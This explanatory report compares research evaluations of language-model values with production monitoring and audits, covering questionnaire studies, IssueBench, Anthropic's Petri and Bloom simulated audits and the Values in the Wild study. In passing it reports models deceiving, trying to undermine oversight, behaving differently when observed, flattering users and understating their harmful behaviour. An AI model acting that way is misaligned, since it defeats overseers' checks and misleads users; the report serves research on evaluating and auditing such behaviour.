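# Why research evaluations of AI values rarely run on deployed systems, and what keeps them out of production audit

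## Evaluation, monitoring and audit: what each measures and when

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make many choices that have no single correct answer, such as how frankly to criticise a user's business plan, whether to take a side in a political argument, and when to refuse a request. A value evaluation tests which normative priorities, such as honesty, fairness or deference to the user, a model's answers express in these cases. Researchers have built many of these tests. The companies that offer models to the public also check them, but mostly for other things and on other schedules, and formal audits of deployed systems have so far made little use of the researchers' methods.

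A study of a model's values published today may use questions written months ago, because the research group then had to put them to the model, score the answers and wait for reviewers. An engineer at a company that uses the model in its product can monitor it on a dashboard while it is in use. On Microsoft's Foundry, a platform for building and running AI applications, the dashboard tracks token consumption (roughly, how much text the model reads and writes), response times, error rates and quality scores. The engineer can also set alerts for answers that miss a quality threshold or contain harmful content. The platform's ready-made evaluators score answers for coherence, fluency, violence and hateful or unfair content, among other things. Customers can add their own evaluators, including one for deference to the user, though Microsoft does not list that among its examples.

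Operators elsewhere monitor much the same things. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found that most attention goes to operational performance, safety, and shifts in a system's inputs and predictions. Fairness gets less attention, and "reasoning and alignment", the category for whether a model's reasoning is legible and correct relative to its goal, ranks near the bottom. The safety category covers harmful, adversarial or policy-violating behaviour, which only partly overlaps with values. A hate speech filter, for example, enforces one priority but doesn't show what the system's other priorities are.

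### Who does each, and for whom

Researchers at universities and AI companies do most value evaluation. They write for other researchers and for the people who train the next model, and nobody has to act on a bad result. Because no team can read many thousands of answers, researchers often use a grader (also called an "LLM judge"), which is a language model instructed to label or score another model's output.

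Monitoring is repeated measurement of a system in use, normally by the organisation that runs it. It uses production traffic, the real conversations and tasks that the system handles. The results go to the operator's staff and are rarely seen by outsiders. Staff may then roll back an update, tighten a filter or decide that an alarm was false.

An audit adds a criterion and some independence. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Audit* page reproduces the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition of an audit as a "systematic and independent process" for gathering evidence and judging objectively how far the audit criteria are fulfilled. The definition also covers internal audits, which an organisation conducts on itself, so the degree of independence varies. An audit produces a reported finding that somebody else, such as a regulator or a customer, relies on.

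That reliance makes auditors careful about what they will certify. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, says that independent evaluations presented as audits will need criteria for both the audit and the auditor. One commenter told the agency that if auditors can be liable for false assurance, AI audits should stay as close as possible to a yes-or-no question. An auditor can turn a measurement of a model's deference into a yes-or-no finding only after someone has decided how much deference is too much, and value evaluations seldom come with such a threshold.

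For companies that build the most capable models, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that outside assessors evaluate systems and practices against relevant standards and verify the developer's safety claims, with "deep, secure access to non-public information". Here, a production audit means an outside audit whose evidence comes from the deployed system and its traffic. An academic study of a laboratory copy does not qualify, even if the researchers are independent, and neither does an engineer's dashboard, which shows real traffic but involves no outside examiner.

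### Four timings

Naveed and colleagues sort monitoring schedules into real-time, scheduled and hybrid. For values, a finer division based on what a result can still change is more useful.

The inline check is the fastest and runs while the model is producing its answer. Engineers call this software a guardrail. It automatically blocks, masks or repairs text that breaks a rule before the user sees it, which no later check can do. But it must run quickly on every message, so it suits narrow questions, such as whether a text explains how to build a weapon, better than judgements about the balance between candour and kindness.

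A check that runs within minutes comes after the user has read the answer, but it can let the operator protect other users on the same day. A grader scores a sample of recent traffic, and the system sends an alert if the scores drop. The sample can be small. Microsoft (2025) gives ten evaluations an hour as an example for its own service, which is 240 answers a day. If the grader flags twelve of them, the estimated prevalence (the share of answers in which the behaviour occurs) is 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3 to 8 per cent. That is precise enough for a common fault, but a behaviour that occurs in one answer out of 10,000 would enter the sample only about once in six weeks. The interval also accounts only for chance in the sampling, so the estimate can be wrong by more if the grader misreads answers.

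Batch measurement means scoring a stored sample of traffic hours, days or weeks after the conversations took place. The delay allows larger samples, slower and better graders, and human review of doubtful cases. The results come too late to help anyone whose conversation was sampled, but they can inform the next model update, the operator's standing instructions to the model, or the company's policy.

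Research papers are the slowest to appear. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), for instance, used ChatGPT traffic from August 2025 to March 2026 and appeared in July. Much of the academic literature lags further. In medicine, *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) measured the time from the release of the newest model family named in a study to the study's publication. The mean had reached 6.08 quarters, about a year and a half, by the second quarter of 2026.

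*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured the distance in capability instead. It compared the models in 12,668 papers with the best model publicly available at the time of testing, using an index maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. The median paper trailed by 10.45 points, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This gap is uncertain because most papers give no test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers that do give a date and whose model has an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points.

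Neither count concerns values, but studies of values go through the same journals and conferences, so a similar delay is likely. By the time a paper appears, the company has often replaced the model it describes. The paper can still improve methods, influence how a company trains a later model, or give a regulator evidence.

### Known answers and live traffic

The laboratory and the live system differ in more than speed. Before release, a team writes its own test questions, so it can decide in advance what a good answer looks like. hamel.dev's *How are evaluations used differently in CI/CD vs. monitoring production?* (2025), a guide for AI engineers, describes the usual practice in CI/CD (continuous integration and delivery), the automated pipeline that tests each change to software on its way to release. The test set is small, often a hundred examples or a little more, and covers the core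 features, faults the team has already fixed and known awkward cases. Because the tests run so often, each has to be cheap to run, and the guide recommends plain code over a grader wherever code will do. For example, if a shop's refund period is thirty days, one line of code can check that the chatbot's answer contains the right number.

Live traffic has no such answer key. When a user describes a quarrel with her sister and asks whether she was in the right, for example, nobody has written down the correct reply. The operator therefore has to use reference-free evaluation, in which a grader judges the answer against a general description of good behaviour. The score then depends on that description and on the grader's biases. The guide also advises operators to track confidence intervals on these scores and to add newly discovered failures to the fixed test set, so that the next version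 is tested on them.

In older uses of machine learning, the correct answer often becomes known only later. A lender learns within a year or two whether a borrower repaid, and can then grade the prediction. Naveed and colleagues found 15 sources that reported missing or late answers of this kind as a difficulty. They add that corrective action can eliminate the evidence, as when a lender refuses a loan and never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Values are harder to grade because no later event settles whether, for example, a model deferred too much to a user. Somebody has to supply the standard, and in the laboratory researchers do so when they design the test.

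### Four obstacles

Cost is the most obvious obstacle to using research methods routinely. A grader is itself a language model, so running one on every conversation adds a second computing bill. Slow methods deliver results about models that have since been replaced, and slow checks cannot screen answers before users see them. There is also no agreed list of values to measure, no agreed metric for any of them and no agreed score that counts as a failure. Outside researchers and auditors usually lack access to the conversations, which the operator holds, and user privacy gives the operator a reason, sometimes a convenient one, not to share them.

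The review by Naveed and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often people in the field mention these obstacles. Eight sources mention the cost of monitoring, nine the absence of standards and ten privacy. Thirty mention organisational and skill gaps, such as unclear responsibility and teams that work in isolation. These counts are a poor measure of severity, and 39 of the sources are websites for monitoring tools, whose vendors have no reason to dwell on cost. Still, the number that mention organisational gaps suggests that some checks do not happen because nobody is responsible for them.

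### What practitioners told NIST

The broadest survey of practitioners is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-4. It reports what NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) learned from 87 papers and from three online workshops, held in April and May 2025 with more than 200 people from federal agencies, companies, universities and civil society. Two reviewers used thematic coding to sort the participants' statements and excerpts from the papers by the kind of monitoring each concerned and the difficulty it described, developing the categories as they went.

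This method is good at identifying problems but cannot measure how common they are. CAISI invited the participants of the two smaller workshops and held the third for the NIST AI Consortium, so the group was not a random sample of the industry. At the third workshop, where people could choose several roles, about 84 identified as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distributors of AI systems. CAISI worked from notes, chat logs and shared documents instead of recordings, and the quotations are near-verbatim. The literature covered ends in June 2025, before the first GPT-5 models.

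Rao and colleagues sorted monitoring into six categories. The table gives the question behind each category and some difficulties that participants or papers reported.

| Category | Question | Difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Few good reference answers; gradual decline is hard to detect |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs lie scattered over many machines |
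| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Little insight into who the users are and what they intend |
| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? | A model may behave differently under observation |
| Compliance | Does the system follow the relevant rules? | Rules change and differ between places; few organisations track breaches of their terms of service |
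| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | No settled measures of benefit to people |

Values are not a separate category. Sycophancy, the tendency of a model to match a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth, falls under human factors, breaches of a company's usage policy under compliance, and well-being under large-scale impacts. An operator who wanted to monitor a model's values would have to draw on at least three categories. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues read as a possible sign that research has neglected the area.

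They sort the difficulties that cut across all six categories into five groups. The first concerns trusted methods and tools. One participant complained of "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against", and others said it is often unclear what to measure. Standards are hard to write because a measure that is useful in one application may be meaningless in another. Participants also asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools. Naveed and colleagues found that, of 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation of it and only nine report a test in live production.

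Visibility and transparency form the second group. The developer of a model often does not know how people use it, because another company runs the product and keeps the logs. That company cannot inspect the model's internals. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed.

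Vendors release new features faster than their customers can arrange to monitor them, and human reviewers cannot keep up as the number of users grows. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of 86 practitioners with deployed agents (systems that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps), found that 74 per cent still depend primarily on human evaluation.

The fourth group, incentives and organisational culture, doesn't fit neatly under any of the four obstacles above. Participants said that vendors won't build monitoring until customers want it, that competition rewards speed, and that companies have little reason to report incidents. Internal procedure can also be a deterrent. One participant described waiting months for approval of field studies that were formally exempt from human-subjects rules.

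The last group is resources, meaning money, computing power and qualified staff. Participants saw two solutions, cheaper monitoring or companies willing to pay for expensive monitoring.

The workshops left some questions open, and three of them bear directly on whether value evaluations can move into production. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Microsoft uses the word for evaluating traffic "at a sampled rate", which in its own example can mean ten answers an hour. A stricter reader might expect a check on every answer. The difference matters in practice because the White House budget office's guidance to federal agencies on using AI refers to continuous monitoring.

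Participants also asked how monitoring differs from an audit. The definition that Rao and colleagues adopt does not answer this, because it counts any measurement after deployment as monitoring, which would include most audits of a live system. The roles of criterion and independence distinguish the two more clearly, but participants doubted that this distinction holds in practice. One asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring when compliance failures are so frequent, and another said that third-party evaluations are often one-off.

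The third question was which metrics from pre-release tests can carry over to production and which have to change. Response time means the same thing in both settings. But researchers compute scores for honesty or political balance from a fixed list of questions, and these scores have no obvious counterpart in production traffic, where every user asks something different and the operator chooses neither the topics nor the wording.

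## Questionnaires and simulated conversations: how researchers test a model's values

Academic researchers most often test a model's values by giving it a questionnaire written for people. A typical example is the Political Compass Test, a quiz on a public website with 62 statements about the economy, religion, sex and society. Respondents answer each with "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 earlier studies that had given this test to language models. They then ran it on ten models to see how much the result depends on the procedure.

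### One questionnaire, step by step

The researcher first turns each statement into a prompt that asks for the model's opinion on, say, "The rich are too highly taxed" and lists the four options. Many models don't choose one. Without further pressure, the four OpenAI models in the experiment gave one usable answer in total, and even the most compliant model, a small one from the French company Mistral, failed to choose on about a quarter of the statements. In a sample of 100 unusable answers, the model stressed in 95 that it could not express an opinion and gave arguments for both sides in 63.

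The test can't score such answers, so researchers usually add a forced-choice instruction, as 10 of the 12 earlier studies did. A mild version tells the model to answer only with the label. Röttger and colleagues also tried telling the model that the user would lose their job if it didn't choose and, in the harshest version, that the user's grandmother would die as well. With these instructions, GPT-3.5 answered at least four-fifths of the statements, but GPT-4 still answered few or none.

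Next, the researcher uses a weighted sum to convert the answers into two coordinates. One runs from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian, with negative numbers for left and libertarian. Finally, the researcher compares the model with people. The Political Compass website publishes positions for politicians, so the researcher can plot the model beside Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Other studies take their questions from international opinion surveys and calculate which country's respondents gave answers most like the model's.

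Small changes in wording can greatly change the result. When asked how it "perceives" the statements, GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic scale and −1.9 on the social one. When asked to "state" its opinion, it scored −3.2 and −4.4. Those two points are farther apart than the positions of Biden and Trump before the 2020 election. GPT-3.5 also agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". Across ten such rewordings, it contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements.

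Answers also changed when Röttger and colleagues asked for short free texts, such as a blog post giving an opinion on the statement, and had GPT-4 label each text as agreeing or disagreeing. On 19 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice version and mostly disagreed in free text. No statement showed the reverse pattern, so part of the difference may come from a tendency to agree with multiple-choice statements regardless of their content. The free-text prompts still required a clear stance, which most real users don't ask for.

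### How stable the answers are

These two experiments used only GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model, and larger models may be steadier. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) put about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics to several models, including Llama 3 and GPT-4o. They checked whether answers stayed consistent across rewordings, related questions on one topic, four languages, and multiple-choice and open formats. Their measure of inconsistency is 0 when all the answers are the same and about 0.46 when a model switches completely between two options. On related questions about one topic, the large version of Llama 3 was more consistent than the 84 human participants, with an average of 0.19 compared with their 0.29.

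The average doesn't show how widely scores varied by topic. Llama 3 scored 0 on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia, which is close to the maximum. Moore and colleagues read the multiple-choice answers from the probability the model gave to each option's letter, which yields a response even where the model would decline to answer in conversation. Most models were somewhat less consistent in open answers. GPT-4 wrote the questions, which may not match the public's view of what is controversial.

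Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, reached a more sceptical conclusion by varying the layout of the questionnaire. They gave five leading models, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. In some runs they reversed the order of the options, and in others they had the model reply with a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers of different countries had a standard deviation of 0.114, and the layout changes often shifted a model's answers by more than that. A researcher could therefore report that a model resembles one country more than another because of the order of the options. This partly conflicts with the study by Moore and colleagues, which found an effect of option order only in smaller models.

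In a second experiment, which was closer to real use than a survey, the models compared job applicants' cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist. The results again depended on procedure, since asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed their preferences on three of six cultural dimensions.

The missing neutral option matters most where a score would be alarming. Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving people in one country and people in another, and reported that it values human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries and also found a ranking when they used a four-point scale without a midpoint. When they added a midpoint labelled "No preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair. This means the ranking can't be taken at face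 value, but it doesn't prove that the model treats nationalities equally in its work, because developers may have trained it to answer such an obviously sensitive question this way.

A neutral option is only a partial remedy. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared the values that models endorse in the abstract with their choices in described situations. When models could stay neutral on the abstract questions, weak preferences dropped out and the remaining ones matched their choices much better. When they could also stay neutral in the situations, many answered "Depends" or "Equal Preference" so consistently that the correlation between their stated values and their choices fell to zero or below.

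### Stated values and behaviour

A stable answer is of little use to an auditor if the model doesn't act on it. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested this on eight open models with a questionnaire that psychologists use to rank ten basic values, such as benevolence and power. To measure behaviour, they used 104 real queries from chatbot conversations, advice columns and forums. Each query came with five prepared replies, which 681 people had rated in an earlier study linking them to particular values. The researchers measured how likely each model was to write each reply.

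Two versions of the questionnaire ranked a model's values in much the same order, with an average correlation of 0.74, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The correlation between either version and the prepared replies was only about 0.3, and it varied from 0.72 for one model to slightly below zero for another. People's questionnaire answers did predict which replies they identified with, so the replies were not simply a bad test.

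Song and colleagues attribute much of the gap to how obvious the questionnaire items are. An item about having "a forgiving nature", for example, is plainly about agreeableness. The models could usually tell which value or trait an item measured, but could hardly ever do so for the real queries. A model can therefore give the approved answer to every item on a theme without having any lasting disposition behind it. The behavioural measure also has a weakness, because a model that assigns a high probability to a prepared reply might still write something quite different when generating its own.

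Models' descriptions of themselves can be a poor guide to their behavior even when the questionnaire is written for chatbots. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) replaced items about people with 300 about chatbot habits, such as refusing too much or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered the items 30 times, and 151 people rated samples of the models' writing. The correlation between self-descriptions and human ratings was 0.09, statistically indistinguishable from zero. It was higher for wordiness (0.40).

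More specific questions can better predict a model's behaviour. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about the exact task they were about to do, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the models' answers predicted their behaviour about as well as people's answers predict theirs, with a correlation of 0.40 across tests of risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy. Answers to broad personality questions did not predict behaviour.

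When the task came in a separate conversation, the correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to about zero. For honesty, which the researchers measured by how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy, it fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Across all the tasks, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive link. The results from separate conversations are the ones that matter for a live system, because users don't start by giving the model a questionnaire. In the shared conversation, the model may have just stayed consistent with text it could still read.

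Operators often give a chatbot a character through the system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's first message. Kocielnik and colleagues tried 30 such characters and found that the characters made models' self-descriptions steadier but did not restore the link between those descriptions and behaviour. When Song and colleagues told models to answer as, for instance, a young or a right-wing person, the questionnaire scores moved in the direction that surveys of real people would suggest. The reply probabilities also moved, but did not follow that pattern. An operator relying on a questionnaire could therefore believe that its chosen character works when customers would see little of it.

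The newest test, *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), ran nine behavioural evaluations on 2026 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, and asked each model to predict its own results. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, the model had to predict how often it would abandon a correct answer in a given school subject after the user objected. Across all nine evaluations, predictions based on a description of the situation had a correlation of 0.04 with actual behaviour. Showing the model the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but it was about as high, at 0.28, when the same question was about "capable AI agents in general". The average behaviour of the other models was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.53. Models also understated their harmful behaviour more when the question was about themselves. An auditor who cannot test a model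 directly would therefore learn more from published tests of its competitors than from asking it.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result from strategic games. Models expressed more concern for other people and the environment when asked about their preferences than they showed in the games, where they favoured their own payoff more strongly.

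*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends using the Political Compass Test because it makes large comparisons practical, and cites work by David Rozado in which models leaned in the same political direction on different questionnaires. The results of Röttger and colleagues partly support this, since both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under every rewording. So the direction of a model's lean may be real even if its measured size is not. But agreement between questionnaires is weak evidence about behaviour, because they share the same transparent format. The two questionnaire versions Song and colleagues used agreed well with each other but poorly with the models' replies.

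There is also evidence that models have consistent preferences of some kind. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) made 20 models from ten companies carry out the tasks they chose, and found that all of them had similar preferences over questions and types of work. This is a good argument for studying models' preferences, though the study inferred them from choices with consequences, not from a questionnaire. Blandfort and Pawar list five papers in which stated values predicted behaviour in particular settings, but they object that few such studies check whether a general description of AI assistants would have predicted that behaviour equally well.

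### Prompts from real users: IssueBench

One response to these problems is to replace the questionnaire with the kind of request that users actually make. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) does this for help with writing. The researchers began with 1.77 million opening messages from five collections of real conversations, removed those not in English or clearly irrelevant, and used GPT-4 to find the 32,100 that concerned political issues. From these they extracted 212 issues, such as AI regulation. Four graduate students then turned the requests for writing help into 3,916 templates, keeping the users' own phrasing and spelling mistakes. Combining every template with a neutral, a positive and a negative framing of every issue produces 2.49 million prompts.

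Another language model scores the stance of each resulting text, from entirely favourable to entirely unfavourable. Bias here means a consistent tendency across thousands of requests, so no single wording decides the result. When the framing was neutral, GPT-4o mini took the same stance in at least half of its answers on 180 of the 212 issues. That stance was clearly for or against on 111 of these issues and balanced on almost all the rest. Some of the one-sided stances are welcome, since few people want a model to give a balanced view of domestic violence.

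Averaging over so many prompts takes a lot of computing. Even the reduced set that Röttger and colleagues used for their experiments has 636,000 prompts. With five answers to each prompt, the grader must read 3.18 million answers per model. An auditor with a narrower question could use far fewer, since testing one issue in its neutral framing takes 5,000 answers.

IssueBench is much closer to real use than the Political Compass Test, but its results still describe models rather than products. The prompts are opening messages, so they don't show what happens when a user argues back. They reflect what people asked at the time of the source conversations, on services other than the one an auditor may be examining. The experiments reached GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's programming interface. A company's own chatbot adds a system prompt and may add web search, memory of earlier conversations and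 filters. Any of these could change an answer's stance. The set also has equal numbers of prompts per issue, so it doesn't show how often users raise each one.

### Simulated users: Petri and Bloom

In longer test conversations, someone has to play the user. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an openly available tool, uses a language model called the auditor to do this. (The name is misleading here, because this auditor is part of the test software and has no independence.) The researcher writes a short instruction describing what to look for. The auditor then invents a situation, writes the user's messages and makes up the output of any tools, such as an email account, while the model being tested responds turn by turn. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript. To test for sycophancy, for instance, the auditor might play a founder who grows more and more annoyed at criticism of a business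 plan.

Simulated conversations put a model under pressure over many turns and let researchers observe its actions as well as its opinions. In the first trial of Petri, a tool that runs such conversations, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 instructions and observed deception, attempts to undermine oversight, and cooperation with misuse. Anthropic has used Petri in the pre-release alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

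It also saves human time. Anthropic says a researcher can test a hypothesis with "only minutes of hands-on effort". The computing demands are larger, because three models take part in every conversation. *AuditBench* (2026) used about 318 transcripts of up to 15 turns for each model, and *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) ran 1,500 audits of up to 30 turns for each training method it compared. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) used a random 50 of its 149 suitable instructions in its main experiments to reduce the cost.

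Shorter conversations are cheaper, but they may lead researchers to report a different result. In *Alignment Forecasting*, after 30 turns, a model trained on filtered data looked slightly less worrying than one trained on unfiltered data, but after ten turns it looked slightly more worrying. The differences were about 0.05 points or less on a ten-point scale, so they may be noise.

Bloom, a later tool from Anthropic, tests for a single behaviour that the researcher specifies. It generates new scenarios and measures how often and how strongly the behaviour appears in them. Anthropic argues that good evaluations take a long time to develop and then become obsolete, because the questions end up in the training data of new models or the models become too capable for them. The frequency Bloom reports is a share of invented scenarios, many of them designed to provoke the behaviour, so it doesn't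 show how common the behaviour is in ordinary use.

Simulated conversations are also sensitive to procedure. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that results can depend on what background the auditor model receives. According to *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), Petri's developers found that absolute scores were unstable across the standard set of instructions, while comparisons between models remained informative. The paper's own runs support the finding about comparisons, since Petri's score for concerning behaviour almost perfectly separated ordinary models from versions whose refusals had been removed. But that difference is very large, and an update to a commercial chatbot would normally produce a subtler one. A target model may also recognise the simulation and behave differently, a problem that Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tries to reduce with more realistic scenarios.

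The target also usually differs from anything the public uses. *AuditBench* gave every target the same generic system prompt. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in 2025, they turned off some of the safeguards that sit outside the model (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). This makes sense for studying how the model itself behaves, but customers use it with the safeguards on. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* tries to narrow the gap by placing the target inside the kind of software that surrounds a deployed coding agent, though only 12 of the available instructions fit well enough to use. An operator could go further and supply its own system prompt and tools, but the users would still be simulated.

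### What an auditor of a live system can use

These scores are most useful for comparing two versions of a system. An auditor can run the same prompts before and after an update, with the system prompt, answer options and grader unchanged, and investigate any large shift. A shift is worth reporting only if it exceeds the spread across rewordings. Rewording alone moved GPT-3.5 by 1.7 points on the economic scale of the Political Compass Test, so a one-point change after an update, measured with a single wording, would not be worth reporting. Khan and colleagues also recommend registering the study design in advance, which would make it harder for researchers to choose the wording that gives the answer they prefer.

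A simulated audit can also show that a failure is possible. If a bank's chatbot gives in to a simulated customer who insists on a wrong interest rate, the auditor has a transcript to show the bank and a specific fault to look for in the logs. A clean result is less informative. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) warns that a low score on a sexism test could lead a company to deploy a model whose actual behaviour is biased.

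No score of this kind supports a finding such as "this system is politically neutral". Röttger and colleagues advise researchers to limit their claims to the setting they tested, and an auditor would have to do the same. The auditor might defensibly report that a named version, with a named system prompt, took one side in a stated share of a fixed set of writing requests.

Better methods can also require access that outsiders lack. The reply probabilities that Song and colleagues used are available for open models and to a company's own staff, but many commercial services do not provide them. An auditor also cannot use any of these methods to learn how often a behaviour reaches real users. If a model gives in to 10 of 100 simulated customers, the rate among actual customers could be far lower if few of them push as hard, or higher if they push in ways nobody thought to simulate. To find out,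 somebody has to measure the values that appear in real conversations.

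## Values in the Wild: values measured in Claude's real conversations

In April 2025, Anthropic published *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), which the company's researchers describe as the first large-scale map of the values a chatbot expresses in ordinary use. They took conversations that people had already had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and had other Claude models label the values in its answers. Using real conversations avoids the main weakness of questionnaires, whose results are often weak evidence of how a model behaves.

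### From 700,000 conversations to 3,307 values

"Values in the Wild" used a random sample of 700,000 conversations from the Free and Pro versions of the Claude.ai website between 18 and 25 February 2025. Because many conversations leave little room for values, a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, first sorted them on a four-level scale. "What's the capital of France?" is on level 1 and a question about the symptoms of diabetes is on level 2, since facts largely settle the answer. Planning a trip to Italy is on level 3, and deciding whether to become a vegetarian is on level 4. The study kept only levels 3 and 4, which left 308,210 conversations, or 44 per cent. This filter excludes some failures of honesty, such as a model misleading someone about the symptoms of diabetes.

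As the grader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each remaining conversation and listed the values in Claude's answers, in one to four words each. Huang and colleagues define a value as a normative consideration that guides how the model arrives at a response. The grader's instructions were to look for places where Claude helped users pursue their own values, raised considerations they had not mentioned, or redirected a request. It could answer "none". For users, it recorded only values they had stated outright. It also chose one of seven labels for Claude's response to the user's values, from strong support to strong resistance, while Haiku identified the task.

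The paper shows how this works on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. In one, a user demands proof that currency trading is forbidden in Islam. The chatbot says it should not take a position on a religious matter, sets out the views of different scholars and recommends consulting one. The grader listed epistemic humility, religious respect, neutrality and deference to expertise as the values, and labelled the response "neutral acknowledgment". But the grader's instructions count any case where the model declines to answer as strong resistance, so another reader could have chosen that label.

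The researchers converted each label into a list of numbers representing its meaning and used *k*-means, a standard algorithm, to group labels with similar numbers. A Claude model drafted names for the groups, and the researchers corrected them by hand. The 3,307 values formed 266 groups, then 26, and finally five.

The last step was a chi-square analysis, which tests whether a value turns up in a given kind of conversation more often than chance would predict. Suppose that 200 out of 10,000 conversations ask for relationship advice and 100 contain the value "healthy boundaries". If the two were unrelated, about two conversations would have both. If 20 do, the researchers divide the difference of 18 by the spread expected from chance:

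r = (O − E) / √(E(1 − p)(1 − q))

Here O is the observed number, E is the expected number, and p and q are the overall shares of the value and the task. The result in this invented example is about 12.9. Huang and colleagues counted anything above 4.33 as significant. They used this strict threshold because they were testing 3,307 values at once. The score rises with sample size, so in a study this large it is better evidence that a link exists than that the link is strong.

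### What the privacy method hides

The researchers analysed the sampled conversations with Clio, an Anthropic tool that summarises usage without showing anyone the chats. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, describes Clio's privacy protections. A model first answers a question about each chat, such as what the user asked for, with instructions to omit personal details. Software then groups similar answers and drops groups with too few chats or users, for example fewer than 50 chats. Another model rates each group's summary from 1, for text that contains names or locations, to 5, for text with only general details.

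*Clio* (2024), Anthropic's paper introducing the tool, acknowledges two remaining risks. Personal details could get through if several layers fail in the same way, and a summary could reveal something sensitive about a community without identifying any individual.

This protection limits what researchers can learn. By default, they could relate only two features of a conversation at a time. They could see which of Claude's values accompanied which user values, but not whether that pattern changed when Claude resisted the user. To find out, they had to draw a second sample of 1.5 million conversations, sort it by response type and analyse each type separately. The minimum group size also removes the rarest behaviour, which may be what an auditor most wants to see. When a figure looks odd, nobody can read the conversations behind it to find out why.

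### What Claude expressed

The grader found at least one value in 98.6 per cent of the subjective conversations, and about four per conversation on average. The most common were helpfulness (23.4 per cent of conversations), professionalism (22.9), transparency (17.4), clarity (16.6) and thoroughness (14.3). Three-quarters of the 3,307 values each appeared in less than 0.04 per cent of conversations, or fewer than about 120 conversations in the whole sample.

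These shares depend on which values the grader judged worth listing. It listed helpfulness in 23.4 per cent of conversations, though Claude presumably tried to help in far more, and a different grader might have listed it more or less often. During validation, reviewers found it hard to tell ordinary helpfulness from an unusual degree of it, and the researchers kept such baseline values in the count.

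Comparisons between tasks are more informative, because a grader's habits should affect all tasks in roughly the same way. "Healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" were unusually common in relationship advice, "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events, and "human agency" in conversations about the ethics of technology. When a user had expressed a value, Claude repeated it in about 20 per cent of supportive responses and 1.2 per cent of strongly resistant ones. Huang and colleagues say they can't tell how much of this repetition is appropriate and how much is sycophancy.

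Claude strongly supported the user's values in 28.2 per cent of conversations and strongly resisted them in 3.0 per cent, or roughly 9,200 conversations. Strong resistance includes refusals and was disproportionately common when users wanted harmful or explicit content. The grader found no user values to respond to in more than a third of conversations. Excluding these raises the rate of strong resistance to 4.7 per cent, so a quoted rate is clear only if it states which conversations it covers.

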